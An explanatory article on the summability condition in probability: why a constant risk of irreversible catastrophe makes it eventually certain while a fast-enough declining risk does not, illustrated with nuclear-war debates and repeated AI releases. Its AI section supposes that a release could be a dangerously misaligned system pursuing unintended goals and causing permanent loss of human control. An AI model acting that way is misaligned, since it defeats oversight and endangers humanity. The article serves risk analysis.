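# The summability condition for surviving a declining risk of AI catastrophe

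## Why would a small but lasting risk make catastrophe certain?

The summability condition is a result in probability theory about recurring dangers. If an irreversible disaster has some chance of happening every year, the chance of escaping it for ever is above zero exactly when the yearly chances add up to a finite number and none of them is a certainty. The condition bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments could go on building powerful AI systems for as long as civilisation lasts, and each new system might bring a small chance of a disaster that nobody can undo. If that risk stays constant, disaster is certain in the end, however small the risk is, but a declining risk may not make it certain, contrary to many people's first thought.

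### Hazard and survival

A catastrophe here is an irreversible event that can happen only once, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Time is divided into equal periods, conveniently years. The hazard h_n is the probability that the catastrophe happens in period n, given that it has not happened before. It includes the risk from all developers and all AI systems together.

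The words "given that it has not happened before" matter. Suppose the hazard is 1% in each of two years. Seen from the start, the chance that the catastrophe falls in the second year is 0.99 × 1%, or 0.99%, because the world has to get through the first year to face the second at all. The chance of getting through both is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. In general the survival probability through period N is the product

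(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_N).

Each further period multiplies this number by at most 1, so it never rises and must approach a limit as N grows. That limit is the probability of eventual survival, and the dispute is about whether it is zero.

A forecast of cumulative risk should count only the years still ahead, which is easy to forget in practice. Next Big Idea Club's *5 Chilling Realities That Bring Nuclear Threat Close to Home* takes a 1% annual chance of nuclear war and correctly calculates a cumulative probability of roughly two-thirds over a century. But it counts the century from 1945 and infers that today's children might have less than an even chance of reaching 2045 without a nuclear Armageddon. About eighty of those years have already passed without one. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through the remaining twenty is about 82%.

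### The constant case

When the hazard is the same every year, the product becomes a power. At 1% a year, survival through N years has probability 0.99^N, which is about 37% after 100 years and about 0.004% after 1,000. A smaller hazard changes the dates:

| Constant yearly hazard | Survival through 100 years | Through 1,000 years | Through 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
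| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 37% moves one column to the right with each row because cutting the hazard to a tenth makes it take about ten times as long for survival to fall to the same level. But for any constant hazard h above zero, the chance of survival, (1 − h)^N, falls below any positive number once N is large enough. It drops below one in a million after about 1,375 years at 1% and about 13,800 years at 0.1%.

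"Certain" here means that the probability of surviving to a given date approaches zero as that date moves further into the future. The probability is still above zero at every finite date, so the calculation by itself gives no date by which the catastrophe must have happened.

### Nuclear roulette

People made this argument about nuclear weapons, using the same arithmetic, long before they made it about AI. In that debate, "survival" means avoiding a nuclear war, although humanity as a whole might well outlive one.

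C. P. Snow, the British scientist and novelist, made an early version of this argument. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recounts that Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", and that Helen Caldicott, who campaigned for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, used the same phrase in the 1980s. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) gives a slightly different form of the 1960 prediction, that several weapons would go off within ten years, and lists it among decades of "consistently unfulfilled" worst cases. The weak part of Snow's prediction was the deadline. No constant hazard below 100% makes an event certain within ten years, and even a 99% chance would require a hazard of about 37% a year. Mueller's list of failed predictions is a fair reply to Snow's deadline, but it doesn't answer the claim that war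 must come eventually, because that claim has no deadline.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer best known as an inventor of public-key cryptography, gave the fullest statement of that second claim in *Nuclear War*, an essay from the later 1980s. The essay begins with Russian roulette, with a fresh spin before each pull of the trigger. With one bullet in two chambers, the chance of surviving thirty pulls is about one in a billion. With six chambers, the player can expect to live three times as long, and with 600, a hundred times longer than that. A player who pulls the trigger of the 600-chamber gun once a day has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and might last several years, but the extra chambers only delay death.

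In world politics, Hellman counts every small war in which the superpowers back different sides as a trigger pull, along with every stray missile and every computer fault. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Each of these events has a tiny chance of starting a nuclear war, and Hellman concludes that over a century they make one "virtually inevitable".

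This reasoning is appealing partly because it seems to work without a good estimate of the risk, which is hard to get. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put it at no more than 1 in 100 when he looked back 26 years later. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the evidence could support either figure. The difference matters little to the argument, because in Hellman's game it changes only the number of chambers.

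Unlike the claim about the long run, the claim about a century depends on the size of the annual risk. A constant hazard has to be about 3% a year to make the chance of war 95% within a hundred years. Hellman's later estimate, which Scouras also reports, was between 1 and 2 in 1,000 per year for a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis that ends in the use of nuclear weapons. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a century would be roughly 10% to 18%. Other routes to nuclear war would add to it, perhaps considerably. Still, on those figures war is far from "virtually inevitable" within a century and becomes so only over thousands of years.

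Hellman argues that neither freezing nor halving the nuclear arsenals would change the outcome, and that even abolishing them would leave the knowledge of how to build new ones. Hellman's remedy is to "put down the gun", which means giving up war as a way of thinking. A freeze or a halving lowers the hazard once, to a new constant, so the probability of survival still tends to zero over time. Putting down the gun reduces the hazard itself to zero. Hellman doesn't discuss a third possibility, in which the hazard keeps falling forever without reaching zero, as it would if someone kept adding empty chambers to the gun between pulls of the trigger.

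Scouras writes that even a very low yearly likelihood of nuclear war would make war nearly certain over enough years, provided the likelihood is "nondecreasing". With that qualifier the claim is true, but it is narrower than it has to be, because some decreasing hazards also make catastrophe nearly certain. One example is a yearly hazard that falls from 2% towards 1% but never below it.

The Strategist objects instead that coin flips and revolvers are the wrong model because they assume independent trials, while human affairs are more like loaded dice. It argues that the risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been so high in 1962, when the missile crisis frightened both sides. This is a good point about coins, but it weakens the inevitability argument less than it seems to, because the product of the (1 − h_n) does not assume independence. Each hazard is already conditional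 on survival so far, so the later hazards include the effect of whatever leaders learn from a near miss. If frightened and careless years alternate, with hazards of 0.5% and 1.5%, the chance of surviving each pair of years is 98.01%, the same to two decimal places as with a steady 1% hazard, and the chance of long-run survival still falls to zero. Lessons from a crisis help in the long run only if they produce a lasting decline in the hazard.

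### The same argument about AI

For AI, the trigger pull is the release of a new system. Many developers build advanced AI, and they will presumably continue for many years. Each release carries some chance that the system is dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and is capable enough to do irreversible harm. One such failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, and because the releases have no obvious end, one of them will eventually go wrong.

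If, for example, twenty developers each release one system a year, and each release has a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly hazard is about 1%, as in the first row of the table. If the number of developers doubles, each has to halve its risk to keep the yearly hazard the same. Whether the hazard rises or falls therefore depends on whether the number of releases grows faster than the risk of each one shrinks, which the argument alone does not establish.

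Defenders of the argument usually state two premises, that the chance of catastrophe on each occasion is never zero and that the occasions never run out. The conclusion also requires a third, which they tend to leave unstated, that this chance does not fall fast enough to make up for the endless number of occasions.

A 2008 exchange makes the missing premise explicit. It began with *Beyond the Reach of God*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky describes having once believed that "the extinction of humanity was not allowed", and argues that nothing in the laws of physics forbids it. The post ends with some hope, since people might still build guardrails into the part of the universe they can reach. In the comments, a reader with the username Zubon took the pessimistic part much further, writing that anyone whose probability of lasting forever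 is not 1 has a probability of 0. Zubon argued that if all of a person's backup plans can fail at once, they eventually will, even if the chance is one in 3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a number far too large to write out in digits.

Another commenter replied that this seems to assume that the probabilities in different periods are independent, and that some process might make the chance of destruction decline exponentially with time, so that the total stays finite. The second point identifies the flaw in Zubon's argument, which assumes the same probability in each of infinitely many trials. An event whose probability shrinks from each trial to the next may never happen. Independence is not the problem, for the same reason as in the nuclear case. The commenter did not claim that the real world works this way. The speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics seemed to rule it out, at least in the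 universe as physicists now understand it, but the commenter would not call the possibility zero.

Another reply in the thread proposed that the risk must fall faster than an inverse function, so that it is less than 1/n at the nth event. Staying below 1/n is not quite enough, because a risk of half of 1/n is always below it and still leaves no chance of surviving forever. A user called wizzwizz4 doubted that anybody could meet such a standard, because it would require finding new and different protections at an ever greater rate, and there would still be a fixed chance that all the backups fail together.

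Wizzwizz4's empirical objection may be correct, but Zubon's claim was about logic, and it is mistaken. The same mistake appears in the case for abolishing nuclear weapons, at least as The Strategist presents it, which relies on the fact that halving the risk every year never brings it to zero. A risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to 2% over all of time, and the chance that the catastrophe ever happens cannot exceed that sum. The probability of surviving forever would then be at least 98%, even though no single year is free of risk. The Strategist's article closes with a similar calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, who assumes a slower decline and still gets a total of only about 5%.

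If the yearly risk halves every year, there is a chance of never having a catastrophe, but if it levels off at 1%, catastrophe is eventually certain. The yearly risk can also approach zero more slowly than by halving, and whether catastrophe is then certain depends on how fast the risk falls.

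## Why does survival depend on whether the hazards add up to a finite number?

Whether a hazard falls fast enough depends on the total of the hazards over all periods, h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + …. Hazards are never negative, so this total is either finite or grows without limit. The theorem is that, if every h_n is below 1, the probability of eventual survival is above zero when the total is finite and exactly zero when it is not. Mathematicians call a sequence of hazards with a finite total summable.

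The probability of survival is the product of each year's chance of survival, but when the hazards are small, it is close to 100% minus their sum. With a 1% hazard in each of two years, for example, the probability of survival is 98.01%, while subtracting both hazards from 100% gives 98%. The gap grows with larger hazards or more years, and the sum can far exceed 100%, but the gap never affects whether the probability of eventual survival is zero.

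### The proof

Suppose first that the total grows without limit. The proof then needs one fact, that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. On a graph, the straight line 1 − x touches the curve e^(−x) at x = 0, and because the curve bends upwards it lies above the line everywhere else. Putting each hazard in place of x and multiplying gives

(1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_N) ≤ e^(−h_1) × … × e^(−h_N) = e^(−(h_1 + … + h_N)).

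The last step uses only the rule that multiplying powers adds their exponents. Once the running total of the hazards reaches 1, the probability of survival is at most 37%. At a total of 5 it is at most 0.7%, and at 13.8 it is at most one in a million. If the total grows without limit, this upper bound shrinks toward zero, and so does the probability of survival. The bound is fairly tight when the hazards are small. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the bound falls to one in a million after 1,382 years, and the actual probability does so after about 1,375.

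Now suppose the total is finite. The inequality above gives only an upper bound on survival, but this case requires a lower bound. A second inequality provides one: the product of the (1 − h_n) is at least 1 minus the sum of the h_n. For two hazards a and b, the product (1 − a)(1 − b) equals 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b because ab cannot be negative. The same argument extends the inequality to further factors, added one at a time.

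If the total is 1 or more, this lower bound is zero or negative, so it is uninformative. We can then split the future into two parts. Because the running total approaches a finite value, there is some period m after which the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. From then on, the chance of surviving any number of further periods is at least 1/2. The chance of surviving through period m is a product of finitely many positive factors, so it is some positive number E. The probability of eventual survival is therefore at least E/2, which is above zero even if E is tiny.

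For example, suppose the hazards are 90%, 60% and 40% in the first three years, then 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving each year. They add up to 2.3. The chance of surviving the first three years is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4%. The later hazards add up to 0.4, so the chance of surviving all of them is between 60% (from the second inequality) and 67% (from the first). The overall chance of survival is therefore between 1.4% and 1.6%.

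Balázs proves the theorem with a different lower bound in *A product-sum lemma*, a short note for probability students at the University of Bristol. For small x, 1 − x is at least e^(−2x), so the probability of surviving the tail is at least e^(−2T), where T is the sum of the hazards in the tail. Balázs also assumes that the hazards tend to zero. This doesn't limit the theorem, because hazards that do not tend to zero have an infinite sum, and the first half of the proof covers that case.

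### From a total to a probability

The two inequalities also give numbers. Suppose the hazards over all of future time add up to 0.5. Eventual survival then has a probability of at least 50%, and at most e^(−0.5), which is about 61%. Its place in that range depends on how concentrated the hazard is:

| How a total of 0.5 arises | Eventual survival |
|---|---|
| 50% in a single year, then nothing | 50.0% |
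| 25% in each of two years | 56.3% |
| 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and so on, halving for ever | 57.8% |
| 5% in each of ten years | 59.9% |
| 1% in each of fifty years | 60.5% |

When the hazards add up to a small total, the range of possible survival probabilities is narrow. For eventual survival to be at least 90% likely, the total must be no more than 0.105, and a total of 0.1 or less is sufficient.

Above a total of 1, the total alone guarantees nothing except that survival is possible, because one of the hazards might be very close to 1. If no single hazard is large, the total again comes close to fixing the answer. With a total of 2 and no hazard above 10%, for instance, eventual survival lies between 12.2% and 13.5%. (The worst arrangement under that limit is twenty periods at 10% each.)

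An example in Durham University's lecture notes *Sequences of events and their limits* provides a good check on this. A monkey hits keys at random on a typewriter with 50 keys, and the chance that any given block of six letters reads "banana" is 1 in 50^6, or about 1 in 15.6 billion. Over ten billion blocks these chances add up to 0.64, and e^(−0.64) is 52.7%, which matches the probability in the notes that the monkey has not typed "banana" in any block. After a hundred billion blocks the total is 6.4 and the probability falls to 0.17%.

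The monkey's blocks are independent of one another, but the approximation can also hold for dependent events. Freedman's *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli* considers dependent events that each have a small probability given everything that came before. If those conditional probabilities add up to nearly the same total, a, however events turn out, then the number of events that happen approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with average a. The chance that none of them happens is therefore about e^(−a).

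### Continuous time

Catastrophes do not wait for the end of a calendar year, and economists who model them usually let time run continuously. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study catastrophes of human origin that cause extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Their hazard rate δ_t is the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time at date t, given survival so far. In a very short interval the survival probability S_t shrinks by a fraction equal to δ_t times the length of the interval. Starting from S_0 = 1, that gives

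S_t = exp(−∫ δ_s ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The integral of the hazard rate over all future time is the area under its curve. This area is the cumulative hazard in continuous time, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call cumulative risk. The probability of eventual survival is e^(−area), which is above zero if and only if the area is finite. Despite its name, cumulative risk is not a probability, because the area, like the sum, can exceed 1.

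In continuous time the formula gives an exact survival probability, whereas the yearly version gave only a range. As the table above shows, survival approaches the upper end of that range when the same total hazard is spread over more periods, and in continuous time it reaches it. An area of 0.5 under the hazard curve means a survival probability of 60.7%, regardless of how the risk is spread over time.

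This is consistent with the first row of the table, where a hazard of 50% in a single year left a 50% chance of survival. A 50% chance of catastrophe within a year needs an area of about 0.69 under the hazard rate, because some of the risk late in the year falls on worlds where the catastrophe has already happened. In general, a year's hazard is 1 − e^(−area for that year), which is always less than the area. A hazard of 1 would require an infinite area, so in continuous time the condition of a finite area already excludes it.

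In *Survival Strategies*, a paper on what it would take for anything from a hard drive's data to a civilisation to last for ever, Eubanks (2008) calls a sequence of yearly survival probabilities "survivable" if their infinite product is above zero. The paper expresses the total hazard over the whole future in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's level that would carry the same danger. If each year's hazard is 60% of the previous year's, the infinite future amounts to 2.5 years at risk. With a first-year survival probability of 99%, the probability of surviving for ever is then 0.99^2.5, or about 97.5%.

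### Common mistakes

A hazard of exactly 1 in any period makes eventual survival impossible, even if the total is finite. Hazards of 1% in the first year, 100% in the second and zero after that add up to only 1.01, but nobody survives the second year. The theorem therefore requires every hazard to be below 1. More generally, the chance of surviving forever cannot exceed the chance of surviving the worst single period. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) derives this limit directly from the product of the survival chances for each period. A hazard of 99.9% in one year caps the chance of eventual survival at 0.1%, but the theorem still applies, so that chance is above zero if the hazards have a finite sum.

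If catastrophe is certain at some point, the later hazards are undefined, because there are no surviving worlds for them to apply to. Biró and Curbelo (2020) adopt the convention of counting each of these hazards as 1 in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*. This makes the total infinite, so the theorem does not need to list this case as an exception.

A hazard can fall toward zero and still leave no chance of surviving forever. It does have to fall to zero, because if it rose back above, say, 0.1% in infinitely many years, those years alone would make the total infinite. But suppose the hazard is 1% a year for 100 years, then 0.5% for 200 years, then 0.25% for 400 years, and so on. It tends to zero, but every stretch adds exactly 1 to the total, and the chance of surviving each stretch is only about 37%. After ten stretches, or about 102,000 years, the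 yearly hazard is down to 0.002% and the chance of having survived is below 1 in 20,000. The total would be finite if the hazard halved every year, but here each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so the total is infinite.

The decline does not have to be steady. Crises can push the hazard up again any number of times, provided the total stays finite. In continuous time, the rate need not tend to zero. It could jump to 10% a year for a month, then repeatedly jump to that level again, each time for half as long as before, and all the jumps together would add less than 0.02 to the total. The yearly hazards would still fall to zero, because the jumps would take up less and less of each year. This is presumably why Trammell and Aschenbrenner write only that the world must "roughly" be on track to become ever safer.

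People can also add up the wrong probabilities. Suppose a forecaster estimates today the chance that the catastrophe first happens in each decade: 20% for the first, 16% for the second, 12.8% for the third, and so on, each figure four-fifths of the one before. These figures fall and have a finite sum, but they aren't hazards. To get the hazard for a decade, the forecaster has to divide its figure by the chance that the world is still there when the decade begins. That is 16% divided by 80% for the second decade and 12.8% divided by 64% for the third. Both come to 20%, so the hazard is constant and catastrophe is eventually certain.

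Such unconditional probabilities have a finite total in every possible forecast, so a finite total is not evidence of eventual survival. The catastrophe can happen for the first time in only one period, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. If they add up to less, the difference is the probability of surviving for ever. The forecaster's figures add up to exactly 100%, which makes that probability zero. If they had been 20%, 8%, 3.2% and so on, each two-fifths of the one before, they would have added up to a third, leaving a two-thirds chance of surviving for ever. The corresponding hazards do fall, from 20% to 10% to about 4.4% and so on.

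Changing the hazards in a finite number of periods cannot affect whether eventual survival is possible, as long as no hazard becomes 1 or stops being 1. For example, ten years at an annual hazard of 10% leave a survival probability of 35%. Removing that hazard, with everything later unchanged, multiplies the probability of reaching any later date by almost three, and does the same for eventual survival. A 10% probability of eventual survival would rise to 29%, but a probability of zero would stay at zero. Sandberg and Armstrong use the same reasoning in the other direction. One can always slightly relax a plan that has a positive chance of lasting for ever by repeating one period's hazard, because this only multiplies the chance by one more factor above zero.

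Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same pattern when a leap in technology lets the world skip a dangerous stretch, which removes part of the area under the hazard curve. The leap raises the chance of eventual survival if the total area was finite, but if the area was infinite, it stays infinite and the final outcome doesn't change. Such gains still have value in that case, because people who live through the dangerous stretch benefit from its being safer.

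### Independence and the Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Neither the proof nor the product it starts from assumes that outcomes in different years are independent. For example, a flaw that persists from one AI system to the next changes the size of the hazards but not how they combine in the product.

Readers who have taken a course in probability may doubt this, because the theorem resembles the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, one of which requires independence. The lemmas go back to work on "denumerable probabilities" that Émile Borel published in 1909, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Borel, Émile*, and Francesco Paolo Cantelli published on the subject in 1917. They concern an infinite sequence of events. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This first lemma holds whether or not the events are independent. The second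 lemma is that if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen.

The first lemma is too weak to prove that survival is possible, because it shows only that the number of catastrophes is finite, and a single catastrophe rules out survival. For example, if a catastrophe is certain to happen in the first year and cannot happen again, the probabilities add up to 1 and the lemma correctly implies that it happens only finitely often, but the chance of survival is zero. Proving a positive chance of no catastrophe requires the step in the proof above that splits off a tail with a total below 1/2, and it requires every hazard before that tail to be below 1.

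The second lemma is closer to the other half of the theorem, and its proof uses the same inequality, 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). The proof in *Unit 9*, Harvard University's notes for a course on probability theory, replaces the probability that none of the events happens with the product of the probabilities that each one does not happen. This is valid for independent events but not in general. With hazards, the product is correct without assuming independence, because each factor is already conditional on none of the earlier events having happened.

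Durham University gives a simple case in which the second lemma fails without independence, where every event on the list is the same event. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all AI systems share one hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, is enough to cause a catastrophe in any year. For each year considered alone, the probability that the flaw is present is 50%. Those probabilities add up to infinity, but there is still a 50% chance that there is no flaw and no catastrophe ever happens. The hazard, however, is 50% in the first year and zero after that, because a world that survives the first year has no flaw. The hazards add up to 0.5, which is finite, so the theorem correctly allows survival.

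Both sets of lecture notes include a subtler example, in which the probabilities decline. A number X is picked at random between 0 and 1, and the nth event is that X is less than 1/n. To apply this to survival, let X be the strength of a safeguard that nobody can measure, and let the worst attack on it have strength 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The safeguard fails if an attack is stronger than it is. The unconditional chances of failure are therefore 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have an infinite sum. But a safeguard that withstands the first attack will withstand all the weaker ones after it, so the hazards are 1/2, 0, 0, … and half of such worlds survive for ever. Adding up the unconditional chances and applying the second lemma would wrongly imply that every world fails.

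Mathematicians have long known the conditional version. Chung and Erdős (1952), in *On the application of the Borel-Cantelli lemma*, set out to improve on what a reviewer called "Borel's condition", that the probabilities of each event, given that none of the earlier ones happened, add up to infinity. F. Thomas Bruss later put the idea in a form that fits a catastrophe. Bruss considers whether the event has happened *by* period n, rather than in period n. Once that is true, it stays true. If the probabilities that it becomes true in the next period, given that it is not true yet, add up to infinity, then it becomes true with probability 1. Biró and Curbelo adapt Bruss's proof to show the converse, so an infinite total of hazards is both necessary and sufficient for the event to be certain. The result that an infinite total makes the event certain is an exercise in Rick Durrett's graduate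 text on probability, and *Solutions to the Selected Exercises in R. Durrett's Probability* contains a proof that does not assume independence.

Biró and Curbelo also use the theorem to determine whether events that can recur, such as false alerts in a missile warning system, will continue forever. For any starting period, the hazard in each later period is the probability of an alert then, given that there has been none since the start. The alerts are certain to continue forever exactly when these hazards add up to infinity for every starting period. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the sum of the hazards from the present is enough.

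## How fast must the hazard fall?

A hazard that falls by the same percentage every year has a finite total, however small the percentage. If the percentage shrinks over time, the total may be finite or infinite. The boundary between the two cases is close to a hazard of c/n, where n is the number of the year and c is a constant.

### A fixed percentage every year

In a geometric decline, each year's hazard is a fixed fraction r of the one before, so the hazards are h_1, h_1 × r, h_1 × r² and so on. Call their total T. Multiplying every hazard by r gives the same list without its first entry, so rT = T − h_1, and therefore

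T = h_1/(1 − r).

The denominator, 1 − r, is the fraction by which the hazard falls each year. A hazard that starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year sums to 1%/0.2, or 5%.

This is Garwin's calculation, which comes from a discussion that Harper's published in 1985 as *Is There A Way Out?*. The moderator, Thomas Powers, opened by predicting that if the enmity between the United States and the Soviet Union went on long enough, it would end in the war they were preparing for. Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb and was defending nuclear deterrence, disagreed. If the chance of war is 1% this year and people manage to reduce it each year to 80% of what it was the year before, then the chance that war ever comes is about 5%. (The exact figure is 4.9%.)

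The 5% depends on the cuts continuing at the same rate. On Garwin's schedule, the yearly chance of war is about 0.1% after ten years and one in seven million after fifty, and almost 90% of the total risk comes in the first ten years. Garwin gave no reason to expect such steady progress, but he didn't need one to show that a risk can last for ever without making war inevitable. Robert Johansen of the World Policy Institute argued in the same discussion that deterrence must always have some probability of failing, because otherwise it would cease to deter. If Johansen was right, the cuts have to stop somewhere above zero, and the yearly risks add up to infinity.

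The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, quotes Garwin's figure of 5% and concludes that people can live moral lives with a risk of that size. He contrasts it with the argument that a 1% chance of war in forty years becomes 99% after eight thousand years. (With a constant hazard it would be 87%.) But the 5% depends on yearly cuts in the hazard, so anyone who quotes it decades later has to ask whether those cuts took place. If Garwin's schedule had started in 1985, the chance of nuclear war during 2023 would have been about 1 in 480,000. Hellman's estimate of 1 to 2 in 1,000 a year, for a single route to war, is 500 to 1,000 times higher. Someone who still puts the yearly chance near 1% can restart Garwin's calculation from today only if the cuts also start today.

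Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, analysed the problem for any starting probability and any annual reduction factor. If the reduction factor is constant, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. That probability goes to 1 if there is no reduction, or if "the reduction proportion decreases ...".

The last of these results may look surprising, since the hazard keeps falling. Suppose the first cut is 20% and each later cut is nine-tenths of the one before (20%, 18%, 16.2% and so on). A hazard that starts at 1% then never gets below about 0.12%. This follows from applying the summability theorem to the cuts instead of the hazards. The fraction of the original hazard that remains is the product of (1 − cut) over all the years. That product approaches zero only if the cuts have an infinite sum, and here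 their sum is finite.

Avenhaus and colleagues emphasise the significance of the reduction factor in the trade-off with the starting probability. The formula makes it easy to see how far this is right:

| Yearly cut | Eventual survival, starting at 2% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 81.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 66.9% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
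| 1% | 13.4% | 36.7% | 90.5% |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the starting hazard reduces the total risk by as much as doubling the yearly cut. For example, a 2% starting hazard with a 10% yearly cut gives the same total as a 1% starting hazard with a 5% cut. Small changes in r can have large effects, because lowering r from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the cut and so halves the total risk. Only the cut, however, determines whether there is any chance of surviving indefinitely.

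Eubanks's "years at risk" expresses the same formula in more intuitive units. For a change coefficient b, the total is 1/(1 − b) years, so Garwin's infinite future carries the same danger as five years at this year's level. Eubanks's model differs slightly in that b multiplies the logarithm of each year's survival probability rather than the hazard. The probability of surviving for ever is then exactly p^(1/(1−b)), where p is the chance of surviving the first year. For Garwin's numbers this gives 0.99^5, or 95.1%, the same as the direct calculation to that precision. The results differ more with a first-year hazard of 50% and b = 0.6, where Eubanks's formula gives a 17.7% chance of survival and hazards of 50%, 30%, 18% and so on give 21.7%.

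### Power laws

Most ways of getting better at something do not keep delivering the same percentage improvement every year. The hazard can still go to zero if the yearly percentage cut shrinks slowly enough. In a power-law decline, the hazard in year n is c/n^p, and the cut in year n is roughly p/n. With p = 2, for example, the hazard falls by 17% from year 10 to year 11, by 2% from year 100 to year 101, and by 0.2% from year 1,000 to year 1,001.

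We can tell whether such hazards have a finite total by comparing them with the area under the curve c/x^p. We represent each year's hazard as a bar of width 1 and height c/n^p, between x = n − 1 and x = n. The curve falls, so every bar from year 2 onwards fits underneath it, and these hazards add up to less than the area under the curve to the right of x = 1. If each bar moves one place to the right, its top sticks out above the curve, so the hazards from year 1 onwards add up to more than that area. The total is therefore finite exactly when the area is.

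For p above 1, the area is c/(p − 1), so the total lies between c/(p − 1) and c/(p − 1) + c. With c = 1% and p = 1.1, for example, the bounds are 10% and 11%, and the total is 10.6%. For p = 1, the area from 1 to N is c times the natural logarithm of N, which grows without limit as N increases. For p below 1, the area grows faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same test in continuous time, where a hazard rate proportional to t^(−κ) has finite cumulative risk if and only if κ is greater than 1.

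The size of the exponent matters a great deal, even above 1:

| Hazard in year n | Hazard in year 100 | Eventual survival | Year by which half the total has accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%/n² | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 1 |
| 1%/n^1.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 2 |
| 1%/n^1.1 | 1 in 16,000 | 90% | about 580 |
| 1%/n^1.01 | 1 in 10,500 | 37% | about 7 × 10^29 |
| 1%/n | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | never |
| 1%/√n | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | never |

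A hazard of 1%/n² in year n leaves a better chance of eventual survival than Garwin's schedule, although Garwin's falls far faster in the long run. This is because the power law drops steeply at the start, from 1% to 0.25% to 0.11%, while Garwin's hazard is still 0.64% in the third year. Garwin's hazard doesn't become the lower one until year 33, when little of the total hazard remains under either schedule.

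At exponents just above 1, most of the danger lies in the remote future. With p = 1.1, the risk falls from 1% to a few in 100,000 over the first few centuries, but half of the total hazard still comes after roughly year 580, and a tenth comes after 5.7 billion years. With p = 1.01, the first half of the hazard takes about 7 × 10^29 years to accumulate.

Eubanks uses a slowly improving sequence of nearly this kind to show that "years at risk" can be as large as one likes. If the exponent is 1 + ε, the cumulative hazard over an infinite future equals at least 1/ε years at the first year's level. This lower limit is rather loose at ε = 1, where it is one year and the actual value is 1.64, but it is good for small ε. The actual value is 10.6 years at ε = 0.1 and 100.6 years at ε = 0.01. When ε is small, halving it therefore roughly doubles the cumulative hazard.

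If the hazard falls as 1/n^p with p below 1, the decline delays catastrophe but does not prevent it. Under a constant annual hazard of 1%, the chance of survival falls to one half after 69 years. Under a hazard of 1%/√n in year n, this takes about 1,250 years, but the chance of surviving N years is roughly e^(−0.02√N), which still tends to zero.

### The harmonic case

Two exact products show the difference between the exponents 1 and 2 without any approximation. Start at n = 2, so that no hazard equals 1, and let the hazard be 1/n. The factors 1 − 1/n are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

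(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/N) = 1/N.

Now let the hazard be 1/n². Because 1 − 1/n² equals (1 − 1/n) × (1 + 1/n), the new product is the old one multiplied by 3/2 × 4/3 × 5/4 × … × (N + 1)/N. Those factors also cancel and leave (N + 1)/2. Hence

(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1)/(2N).

After period 10, the chance of having survived is 10% in the harmonic case and 55% in the other. After period 1,000, the chances are 0.1% and just over 50%. Over time, they approach zero and one half, respectively.

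The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is the harmonic series, which gives this decline its name. In *The Harmonic Series Diverges Again and Again*, Kifowit and Stamps count it among the clearest examples of a series whose terms go to zero but whose sum is infinite. Each doubling of time adds about the same amount, as with the earlier hazard that halved over ever longer stretches. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8 and the eight from 1/9 to 1/16.

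With a general constant c, the hazards up to period N add up to roughly c × ln N, so the chance of survival falls approximately as N^(−c). At c = 1%, each doubling of the time survived reduces the remaining chance by about 0.7%, and each tenfold increase reduces it by about 2.3%. The chance keeps falling toward zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain, but it takes about 7 × 10^29 periods to fall to one half. If the periods are years, that is about fifty billion billion times the present age of the universe.

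How long survival remains likely depends heavily on c, because c appears in the exponent. At c = 5%, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 560,000 years, but at c = 10% it does so after only about 527. Someone who knows that the hazard is harmonic, but not whether it started at 1% or 10%, knows that a catastrophe will eventually happen but almost nothing about when.

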